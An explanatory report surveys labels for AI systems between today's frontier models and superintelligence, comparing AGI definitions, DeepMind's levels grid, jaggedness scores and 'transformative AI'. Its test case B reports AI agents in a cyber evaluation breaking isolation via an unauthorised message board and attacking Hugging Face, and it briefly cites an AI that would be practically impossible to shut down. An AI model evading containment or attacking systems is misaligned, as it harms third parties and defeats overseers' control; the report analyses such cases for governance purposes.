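# Names and classes for AI systems between today's frontier models and superintelligence

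## What lies between a frontier model and superintelligence

Writers commonly sort artificial intelligence into three types. Narrow AI performs one kind of task, such as playing Go or predicting the shapes of proteins. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence greatly exceeds people at virtually all such tasks. Some systems fit this scheme badly because they may be able to cause a catastrophe while still performing worse than an ordinary person at many tasks. Others have proposed names for these systems, but none is agreed on. This report uses "intermediate systems" as a neutral placeholder for AI systems that are able to cause a catastrophe but are not superhuman across nearly all cognitive tasks.

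A catastrophe here means death or destruction far beyond the scale of ordinary accidents and crimes, such as an engineered pandemic that kills tens of millions of people. Societies can recover from a catastrophe unless it is existential, meaning that everyone is dead or people have permanently lost control of their future. A class defined by the ability to cause a catastrophe therefore includes more systems than one defined by the ability to cause an existential catastrophe. For example, a model that helps a small group make a dangerous pathogen could cause a catastrophe but might be far from able to end humanity or rule it.

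### The two ends of the range

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the group changes with every major release. Statutes define the term more narrowly. In *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a LawAI review of the field's vocabulary, Matthijs Maas describes three ways to make the term precise. The first is to set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. One proposal sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and another at 2 × 10^24, a fiftyfold difference. The second is to compare a model's abilities with those of the best existing models. The third is to look for particular dangerous abilities, regardless of what other models can do. By that definition, "frontier model" already comes close to meaning an intermediate system.

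The upper end of the range has had a definition since the 1960s. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though many accounts date it to 1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The same argument would apply to a machine that surpassed people only at designing AI, even though that machine would not be ultraintelligent by Good's definition.

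The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its present name and form. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. It could run on one computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The later wording that most people now use, quoted on the introductory site AISafety.info, describes an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of people in "virtually all domains of interest". This report uses lower-case "superintelligence" in that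 sense, although the US executive branch has applied a capitalised "Super Intelligence" to all AI since September 2026.

Definitions of superintelligence differ on which humans the AI must outperform. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, uses the term for AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), compares the AI with large groups instead. It must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time. The paper limits the experts to old technology because, with unlimited time and tools,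 they could build a superintelligence first and hand it the problem. A machine better than every living specialist but weaker than a large research institute would fail this test, though it could pass one against individuals. The paper also allows one superintelligence to consist of millions of instances running in parallel, which is in some tension with Bostrom's refusal to count companies.

AGI falls between today's frontier models and superintelligence, but writers place it at different points. Genewein and colleagues put it at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They add that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks, since present models are. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead defines it by the cognitive abilities that well-educated individuals frequently have. It excludes physical skills, economically valuable specialist know-how, and the combined knowledge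 of all such people. LawAI lists about twenty definitions of AGI by task performance alone.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts the definitions into four families, based on breadth of tasks, the capacity to learn new tasks, a list of abilities, or a single unifying mechanism. It finds each family incomplete and argues for a missing stage between narrow and general AI, defined by adaptivity. This stage fills a gap in the vocabulary, but a system's adaptivity is a poor guide to the damage it could do this year.

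*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a stronger objection to every definition that asks AI to match or exceed human performance. Such definitions leave "human" unspecified, so a claim to have reached AGI can succeed because the claimant chose a favourable comparison group without saying so, or widened or narrowed the set of tasks once the results were in. The paper grants that the approach has a practical defence, since demanding further proof of generality starts to look like metaphysics if a system produces expert-grade work across a wide range of paid jobs. The dispute is partly irrelevant to intermediate systems, because none of these definitions depends on what a system could damage.

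### Danger in one field, weakness in others

Real systems do not improve evenly. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call a model jagged when it reaches expert level on many difficult tasks but fails at others that most people find simple. People are uneven too, so a model counts as jagged only where its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from theirs.

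Morris and colleagues propose a way to measure this. For each task, take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ* and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*:

z = (x − μ) / σ

The result is the number of standard deviations by which the model scores above or below the human average. They then cap it, for instance at 3 in either direction, so that one extreme score doesn't outweigh the rest. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on a mathematics competition with a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, which gives 1.99. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, which gives −1.02. The standard deviation of the capped scores is the model's jaggedness index, here 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro, a later model, has a lower index of 0.91, mainly because it had caught up on the puzzles. These figures only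 illustrate the method, since they cover just two tasks and the human baseline comes from experts for the mathematics but not for the puzzles.

The cap hides differences between dangerous specialists. A model three standard deviations above human experts at designing pathogens scores 3, the same as a model thirty standard deviations above them. Morris and colleagues concede that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary. Averaging across tasks hides even more. A system at the ceiling on one task in ten and at the floor on the other nine has a mean score of −2.4, far below an ordinary person, whether the one task is chess or pathogen design.

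The ladder of narrow, general and super AI works only if each level includes the abilities of the levels below it. With two jagged systems, one may be better at finding flaws in software and the other at everything else, so neither ranks higher. A system's level also doesn't determine how dangerous it is. AISafety.info gives the example of an AI that is neither AGI nor superintelligent but hacks so well that people find it practically impossible to shut down or remove from the internet. LawAI makes a similar point about law, arguing that what matters for public safety is a system's effects and dangerous abilities, which can appear before any system is fully general.

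Adding levels would only partly help. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but not above it, would fall between their AGI and their superintelligence. They don't name this level because they don't need a name for their argument. Even with a name, it would describe a system with broad and fairly even abilities, not one that is superb at a single dangerous thing.

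A serious objection to the idea that danger can come first in one field is that catastrophic acts rarely depend on a single narrow skill. Planning an attack with a biological weapon, for example, takes reasoning and coding as well as knowledge of the domain. A very jagged system may also need people to bridge its gaps, which arguably makes it less likely to escape human control than an even one. Models with weak general abilities may have little effect on society, however high their peaks. Morris and colleagues make most of these points, but they also argue that peaks in certain areas could transform society long before any system reaches AGI, and that an unexpected peak in finding software flaws could endanger power grids or banks before anyone had strengthened their defences.

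The objection seems right about a narrow system acting alone, but it is much weaker when a skilled person uses the system. A trained biologist can already plan and knows how to work in a laboratory, and may lack only the design. The danger of a specialist system therefore depends partly on who has it, and a label that describes only the machine will not capture this.

The policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that people should expect AI abilities to remain extremely uneven. Morris and colleagues also think the unevenness will probably last, but they allow that a sufficiently advanced AGI might learn to overcome its own weaknesses. If that happened quickly, the names for intermediate systems would not be useful for long.

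### Where the range begins

It has become hard to place every released model below the intermediate range and argue only about future ones. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cyber capability under its own safety framework, and it began releasing the model the same month. If that rating means the model could cause a catastrophe, then it is both a frontier model and an intermediate system, and the two classes overlap.

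One can accept these facts and still doubt that conclusion. A company may treat a model as dangerous as a precaution, before anyone has shown that it is. Safeguards may prevent the product on sale from doing what the underlying model can do. And "able to cause a catastrophe" may mean able to cause one alone, or able to cause one when a competent team uses it. LawAI reports that many writers think existing language models and biological design tools may already contribute to catastrophic risks, but contributing to a risk is less than causing a catastrophe.

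Arguments about general ability do not settle where the boundary lies. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told CBS News that today's systems are nowhere near matching humans' general capabilities. Max Tegmark, who researches AI at MIT, told the same outlet that "we're getting so close to being outsmarted". Resolving their disagreement would not establish whether a given model could help someone shut down a country's hospitals.

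### What a definition is for

LawAI counts 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and sorts them into four groups. Some terms, such as AGI and superintelligence, describe the form of a system. Others describe the technical path towards it, its effect on society, or particular critical abilities.

There are so many definitions partly because people want them for different purposes, of which Maas separates three. The technological purpose is to build AI, for which researchers need to agree on what belongs to their field and what its goals are. The sociotechnical purpose is to study AI's effects on the world, so the definition has to include the people who develop and maintain a system as well as the machine. The regulatory purpose is to write rules, so the definition determines which systems a rule covers. For regulation, LawAI adopts the tests of the legal scholar Jonas Schuett, who asks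 that a term be neither too broad nor too narrow, and that it be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. A further proposal is that a developer should be able to tell whether the rule will apply before releasing a model, and ideally before building it.

The relative definition of "frontier model" suits researchers who follow the state of the art, because it always covers the current leading models and drops the rest. In a statute, the same definition would leave a gap. If a leading model in January could help an amateur break into water utilities, and a dozen stronger models existed by December, the rule would no longer cover the January model, even though it had lost none of its ability. LawAI warns of this gap and adds that a model that showed no danger in its first tests may later become harmful when people reuse it or combine it with other tools. A legislature could keep revising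 the definition to catch such models, but it would then lose the convenience that made a relative definition attractive.

Maas calls the wider problem governance misspecification, which occurs when a law meant to prevent some harm is written in terms of a stand-in that doesn't fully match the harm. The Outer Space Treaty was meant to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, but it banned placing them "in orbit". That wording left a loophole for a Soviet system that could send nuclear weapons through space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit. Being among the best models is a similar stand-in for being dangerous.

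### Five test cases

Anyone who proposes a label can choose examples that suit it, so it is fairer to test every label on the same systems. Of the five systems below, two are real and three are hypothetical.

(A) GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model that OpenAI began to roll out on 3 September 2026, at first to a limited set of organisations. OpenAI rates it Critical for cyber capability, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

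In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a cyber evaluation exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CBS News described the attacker as a single AI model, so the number of systems involved depends on whether one counts agents or models.

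(C) A biological design model is far better than human experts in its field and useless outside it. It cannot plan an attack, buy materials or persuade anyone to help, so a person would have to do all of that.

(D) An AI equals the median professional at all remote work, and its owner runs a million copies. AISafety.info describes a similar concept, the researcher Ajeya Cotra's "virtual professional", a program that can do most remote jobs.

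(E) An AI excels only at AI research and could build a much stronger successor. It resembles what AISafety.info calls seed AI, a system skilled enough at AI programming to start a chain of improvements that might end in superintelligence. Any resulting harm might come only from the successor.

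## Levels that compare AI with people

One way to sort these five systems is by how well they perform compared with people. The best-known scale of this kind comes from *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023). The paper reviews nine earlier definitions of AGI and draws out six requirements for a good one. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, and should consider both how well the system performs and how broadly. It should cover cognitive tasks, including learning something new, but not physical ones. It should judge a system by its potential, whether or not anyone has released it, using tests that resemble tasks people value in real life. Finally, it should mark stages on the way to AGI, because a single threshold leaves every earlier system unclassified.

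### The DeepMind grid

The rows of the grid measure performance and the columns measure breadth. A narrow system does a clearly limited task or set of tasks, whereas a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks. Level 0 is for things that are not AI, such as calculators.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
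| 2 Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3 Expert | At least the 90th percentile | DALL-E 2, an image generator | None |
| 4 Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays Go | None |
| 5 Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | None |

Above Level 1, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill being graded. A grade for English writing, for example, compares the system with people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the levels much more demanding in specialist fields. A system might outscore 60% of all adults on virology while knowing almost nothing about viruses, but it would need to know a great deal to outscore 60% of virologists.

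To earn a level in the general column, a system must reach it on most cognitive tasks, and it may do better on some. In September 2023, ChatGPT and its rivals were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right, so Morris and colleagues put them at Level 1. They don't specify what share of tasks counts as "most". They expect it to be very high but probably not 100%, because people have gaps too and still count as generally intelligent.

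The grid has only two columns, and other researchers have tried to add categories between them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use five degrees of generality, the fourth of which requires an agent to work successfully across most human cognitive domains. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that Morris and colleagues treat breadth as all or nothing. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) instead marks out cells of the grid for a "specialized generalist", which beats experts in at least one field and keeps reasonable abilities elsewhere. Many current models fit this description.

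A separate scale measures autonomy, or how much of the work people hand over to AI. Its six levels are no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert (the AI leads the work) and agent (the AI acts entirely by itself). Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but people don't have to use them. The owner of a superhuman system could still restrict it to answering questions. Risk depends on both scales. For example, Morris and colleagues associate consultants with misplaced trust, and agents with misalignment and the concentration of power.

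"Levels of AGI" also says that extreme risks are most likely to emerge at Levels 4 and 5 of the general column, while below Level 3 the danger comes more from what people do with the system. It then says that the order in which a system acquires skills matters, so strong chemical engineering without strong ethical reasoning may be a dangerous combination. These claims are in tension, because a system could have that combination at Level 1 or 2. The second claim is more useful for intermediate systems, but the grid records only a system's overall level, not the order in which it acquired its skills.

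The paper deliberately leaves out the tests and pass mark that a policymaker would need to define AGI using its grid. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, still suggested in *Import AI 348* (2023), an issue of his newsletter, that the next time people tried to define AGI in policy, others could just point them to the paper.

### Why DeepMind plans for Exceptional AGI

The company has since used Level 4 to limit the scope of its own safety research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) covers an AI system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It addresses "severe harm", meaning incidents large enough to significantly harm humanity, and leaves for later work the new risks that only superintelligence would bring.

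"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" covers AI only up to Level 4, because safety researchers can test methods against abilities they can foresee but can only guess about much stronger systems. AI could still go further. According to the paper, there is no fundamental barrier at the human level, and powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030. Stopping at Level 4 depends on an assumption the paper calls continuity, which is that general abilities will not jump far ahead of the computing power and research effort that go into them. If that is right, methods that work at one level give researchers some time to prepare for the next, although automated research could make that time short.

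"Exceptional AGI" is therefore close to an official name for one kind of intermediate system, one that is dangerous but not yet superintelligent. The level helps researchers decide what to prepare for, but it plays little part in how Shah and colleagues handle misuse. They test whether a model has particular dangerous capabilities and strengthen its safeguards if it does. These tests determine when a company has to act, and a model far below Level 4 overall could fail one.

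### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI*, whose first author is Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, replaces the open-ended "most tasks" with a fixed list of abilities. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by looking for groups of mental tests on which the same people tend to do well. Most modern intelligence tests draw on the theory. One version of it has 16 broad abilities, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and his co-authors leave out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. Hendrycks and his co-authors turn the rest into ten abilities worth 10 points each.

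| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Each ability is divided into parts. General knowledge, for example, has 2 points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. Many of the tasks are easy for people, such as saying what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete (common sense) or recalling the gist of a story (memory). The jagged pattern is clearest in GPT-5's scores for mathematics, where it got full marks, and for storing new memories, where it got none.

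A system counts as AGI only if it scores 100%, so the definition allows no gaps. But the published score is an average, which can be high despite a large gap. A system that was perfect at everything except storing new memories would score 90%, and a reader might think it was nearly AGI. A model that scores 57% may also be less than 57% of the way to AGI in time or effort, because the missing points may be the hardest to gain.

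The theory does not specify how to add up the points. Hendrycks and his co-authors chose equal weights to reward breadth, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that the scorer still decides what weights to use, how to adapt human tests to machines and how to combine the results. It also finds the definition unclear on whether a system qualifies if it can do the tasks only when prompted.

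In August 2026, the definition's official website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so these scores are poor evidence about newer models. Even an up-to-date score would be a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. The definition leaves out specialist know-how, so a model's score would not rise if it learned to design pathogens.

### Profiles instead of totals

Google DeepMind has moved away from a single number. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes its own list of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Testers would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at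 least an upper secondary education, then report the share of people each system outperforms on each faculty.

The 2023 grid compares AI with skilled adults, but this sample can include someone who finished school and never studied biology. The 99th percentile is therefore easier to reach here in any field that takes years of training. Burnell and colleagues accept that even a representative sample will not capture the full range of human ability, and they want further checks before anyone draws conclusions from a system that reaches the 99th percentile in every area.

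So far the framework is only a proposal. The paper profiles hypothetical systems, and good tests are lacking for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The paper singles out systems that beat the median person in all ten faculties, and others that reach the 99th percentile in all ten. Using those descriptions as levels would mean classing each system by its weakest faculty.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and takes a system's worst result within each family. The system reaches a level only if that result passes the level's threshold in every family, so one bad test can keep it from reaching the level.

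### How the rule changes the level

Suppose a system is at the 95th percentile of skilled adults in eight of ten abilities and at the 20th percentile in the other two. Its average percentile is (8 × 95 + 2 × 20) / 10 = 80, its minimum is 20, and 80% of its abilities are at expert level. The system falls in a different row of the DeepMind grid depending on which of these three figures is used.

| Rule | Result | Level |
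|---|---|---|
| Average percentile | 80 | Competent |
| Weakest ability | 20 | Emerging |
| Highest level reached in more than half of abilities | 8 of 10 reach the 90th percentile | Expert |
| Highest level reached in at least nine of ten abilities | Only 8 of 10 reach even the 50th | Emerging |

The last two rows use the same rule with different pass marks. Raising the mark from "more than half" to "nine of ten" drops the system from Expert to Emerging. It skips Competent because its two weak abilities fall below even the 50th percentile. Morris and colleagues expect the pass mark to be very high, so their grid would probably place this system at Emerging, alongside the ChatGPT of 2023, though few people who worked with the system would describe it that way.

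Even "the average" is ambiguous, because equal steps in percentile are not equal steps in skill. If skill follows a bell curve, moving from the 94th percentile to the 99th takes a much larger gain in skill than moving from the 50th to the 55th. The 95th percentile lies 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, and the 20th lies 0.84 below it. With weights of 80% and 20%, averaging the two percentiles gives the 80th, but averaging the two skill levels gives about 1.15 standard deviations above the mean, which is the 87th percentile.

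There is also a range of rules between the average and the minimum. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) scores models across many values of an exponent, *p*, which controls how much a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another. The standard formula for an average of this kind, for ten abilities *x*₁ to *x*₁₀, is:

M = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average, 80. The result falls to about 70 as *p* approaches 0, and is about 54 at *p* = −1. As *p* approaches −∞, the result approaches the minimum, 20. The choice of *p* matters even more when a model scores zero on an ability. GPT-5 scores zero for storing memories, so its overall score falls from 57% at *p* = 1 to 0% as *p* approaches 0.

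The argument for penalizing weaknesses in an AI system's scores is based on an analogy with people, for whom an extreme deficiency in one mental ability usually causes serious difficulty in everyday life. This is a good reason not to call a system with a large gap in its abilities "general", but a weaker reason to call it safe, because a skilled user or another program may fill the gap. No rule that combines only the system's own scores can account for that help.

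### Powerful AI and intermediate superintelligence

"Powerful AI", a label used by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, falls near the top of the grid. He used it in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, partly because he found "AGI" imprecise. He meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and can work unsupervised on tasks that take days or weeks. It has no body but can operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

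A Nobel laureate is far above the 99th percentile of skilled adults in at least one field, so a single copy of the AI belongs at the top of Level 4, or at Level 5 in any field where it outperforms everyone. On the autonomy scale it is an agent. The grid doesn't measure the number of copies or their speed, which distinguish a country of geniuses from a single genius. (A similar label, "top-human-expert-dominating AI", also compares systems with the best specialists.) Level 5 has the same limitation because it compares a system with each individual. Outperforming humanity as a whole is the test for what Raymond Arnold calls overwhelming superintelligence.

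The software engineer Steve Newman proposed the other label, in Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*. He uses it for the point at which AI begins to modestly exceed human ability across almost all economically meaningful tasks, and he has in mind complex, open-ended work such as designing better AI. Despite the similar name, this class is much smaller than this report's intermediate systems, which need not be good at most things. On the grid, such AI would be Competent if it were slightly better than the typical professional, and Superhuman if it were slightly better than the best one. The closest match in the 2023 paper is OpenAI's old definition of AGI, systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which Morris and colleagues place at Exceptional.

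Newman wrote in the GPT-4 era, but his reason for naming this period still applies. He thinks people must learn to manage AI smarter than themselves by the time the period begins, and that much of the critical safety work will happen during it. He also explains why a small gain in ability can have large effects. A less able programmer might need twice as many steps for a project and spend twice as long on each, so the project takes four times as long. The difference grows with more layers of planning, and below some level of ability the project fails. Two systems a few percentiles apart may therefore accomplish very different things, and an AI may go from incompetent to highly competent at a task within one generation of models.

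But he expected this stage to last years, if not decades, because research also has to wait for experiments and computing hardware. That is a guess about AI research as a whole, and he could not tell whether a superintelligent researcher would be three times or a thousand times as productive as a person.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) divides general-purpose AI into human-competitive, expert-competitive and superhuman, which it matches to weak, partial and full AGI. Expert-competitive AI performs most tasks at the level of a human expert, with significant but limited autonomy. This level roughly fills the gap that Genewein and colleagues left unnamed between their AGI and their superintelligence. Because the label combines ability and autonomy, the classification has no obvious place for an expert-level system that acts entirely by itself.

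### The five cases on the grid

GPT-6 Astra (A) clearly belongs in the general column, but its row depends on the rule. It would rank high on a test of software security and lower on whatever it does worst, and nobody has published the full profile needed to determine the row. The public version also refuses advanced cyber requests. Morris and colleagues grade potential, so they would grade the unrestricted model, but an outsider who tested only the public version could easily give the same model a lower grade in cyber security.

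The million professionals (D) fit the grid best, but they also show its limits most clearly, because a system's level doesn't depend on how many copies are running. An AI equal to the median professional at all remote work is Competent AGI almost by definition, whether its owner runs one copy or a million. That is two levels below the systems DeepMind's safety plan addresses. Yet Shah and colleagues themselves point out that automating existing human abilities and running them at much greater scale and speed could achieve things qualitatively beyond what people accomplish. A million competent copies running around the clock might do far more damage than a single exceptional system.

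The AI researcher (E) fits the intermediate degrees of breadth that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose better than it fits the narrow column. It is superb in one field, which suggests a narrow Superhuman or Exceptional system, but AI research involves mathematics, programming, planning and experimental design, so it is hardly as narrow a task as Go. The system can design better AI, which is the ability that most concerns Newman. It is still not an intermediate superintelligence, because that would require it to exceed people at almost all economic tasks.

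The grid classes the biological design model (C) as Superhuman Narrow AI, the same class as AlphaFold, because it is far better than human experts in its field and useless outside it. The grid has no dimension that separates the two, although C is a dangerous weapon designer and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. The scales for general intelligence do worse. C would score close to zero on the scale in *A Definition of AGI*, far below GPT-4's 27%, so a government that used the total score to decide which systems to examine first would examine it last. A minimum rule could not distinguish C from GPT-4, since both score zero on some abilities.

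The agents that attacked Hugging Face (B) raise the question of what to grade. If testers grade the model, its level is the same whether one copy is running or 1,200 are. Burnell and colleagues recommend grading the whole system, including its tools and any ability to call on other AI systems, which would help with a planned team of agents. But OpenAI had not planned for these agents to work together, so a tester who followed OpenAI's design would have graded a single agent and missed the group. The autonomy scale has the same weakness, because it describes how much control designers and users choose to give up, and nobody chose to let these agents attack a company.

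### Whether "AGI" is still a useful word

The 2023 grid was partly an attempt to reconcile rival definitions of AGI by giving each its own row. For example, Morris and colleagues matched Emerging with the view that language models were already AGI, and Competent with the older idea of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. Toner argues in a 2026 essay that the definitions now differ too much for the term "AGI" to be worth keeping.

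She argues that people expected AI to improve evenly. If it had, it would have met all the definitions at about the same time, and the differences between them would have mattered little. Because its abilities are jagged, it can meet one definition many years before another. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When the term came into use in the early 2000s, AI was far outside the cloud, and "general" usefully distinguished the distant goal from the narrow systems of the day, such as spam filters. Today's models are inside the cloud. They meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so two people can use the term in one conversation and mean completely different things.

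Events since have supported her. On 6 September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" about GPT-6 Astra. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, but the consultancy Forrester, in its commentary *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, accuses him of moving the goalposts too. According to Forrester, he switched from that definition to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like tests for superintelligence.

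The best reply to the objection that "AGI" is vague is that a vague word can still indicate a general direction. Toner accepts this as a general point and notes that "love" and "justice" are vague too. Some cases are also clear: a spam filter is not AGI, and a machine that could do every job in the economy would be. A company that says it is building AGI is telling people that it wants something much broader than its current products, even if it could not say exactly at what point it would have succeeded.

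Toner answers that a vague term is useful for pointing to a kind of AI only while that AI is far off. For many purposes she would use "superintelligence" instead, which she considers equally vague but still far enough ahead. That term will have the same problem once AI gets close to superintelligence. When someone means that a particular development will change everything, she would have them name it, for example as fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as people, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Fully automated AI research describes case E better than any row of the grid does.

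She is right about claims that depend on where AGI begins, such as a forecast of when it will arrive or a law that applies to it. The reply works for statements of ambition, which don't need an exact boundary. "We are building AGI" may still give an investor a rough idea of where a company is heading. But intermediate systems mostly raise questions that depend on the boundary, and several are already in the range where it is unclear whether they count as AGI. If a rule applied only to AGI, the company's lawyers would have to guess whether it covered GPT-6 Astra.

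## Labels based on the work AI does and its effect on society

Several other labels are based on what happens once companies and governments put AI to work, which comparisons between AI and people leave out. The most common is "transformative AI", which Holden Karnofsky introduced while he was deciding what Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, should fund. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that causes a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

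That leaves a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed version. AI is transformative if it meets any one of three conditions:

- It could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of all wages, unaided and for about what people cost.
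- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The year in the second condition matters because people would presumably move into new jobs if AI took over most existing ones. A test based on whatever jobs people held at the time would therefore keep getting harder to pass.

Karnofsky thought AGI or superintelligence would probably meet the second condition, but he wanted the class to be wider than either. A system that could only read scientific papers, form hypotheses and design experiments might still speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did. Transformative AI therefore includes some intermediate systems that are poor at most things.

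He also meant a very large change. Open Philanthropy later wrote that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. It charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the industrial revolution changed them far more than the world wars or the Black Death did. This makes the label awkward to use for dangerous systems. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's people or more, yet an AI system that caused a plague on that scale might not count as transformative.

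Ajeya Cotra forecast the arrival of transformative AI for Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview by Daniel Filan, she said that such AI would make economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25. Annual growth would rise from about 2.8% to about 32%.

Her working example was the "virtual professional", which would do remote jobs about as well, as quickly and as cheaply as a person. She considered this sufficient for a model to be transformative, but not quite necessary. A transformative model could have gaps and be somewhat less capable than a person overall if it was good enough at enough tasks. She also imagined many copies of the model working throughout the economy.

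### Three grades of transformation

Other writers soon used the term differently. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compares four definitions. One of them, from the political scientist Michael Horowitz, covers any AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. This definition describes the AI's ability and does not mention its effects.

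Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that every transformative change is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. They sort these changes into three grades by how many parts of life they affect and how extreme they are.

| Grade | What the AI has the potential to change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
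| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | The same, but enough to cause radical changes in measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to the top grade here, not the middle one, so one person may use the phrase to mean a change on the scale of electricity while another means one on the scale of the industrial revolution. The grades are still helpful because the lowest one names a kind of change that Karnofsky's definition can miss. Nuclear weapons did not raise productivity across the economy, but they permanently changed how great powers fight and threaten each other. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that AI surveillance or swarms of armed drones could have a similar effect without any further technical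 advance.

### Why effects are a poor trigger

People can't easily tell that an industrial revolution has begun until much of it has happened. Open Philanthropy suggests that the first one's impact may have been more or less guaranteed by 1810, although most of it came later, and that AI developments could lock in a transition in the same way. If so, people could not confirm that the label applied until after their best chance to influence the outcome had passed.

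Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define their grades by potential impact, which lets people grade a system early but requires them to forecast its effects. Two experts could agree on everything a model can do today and still give it different grades because they disagree about how society will use it.

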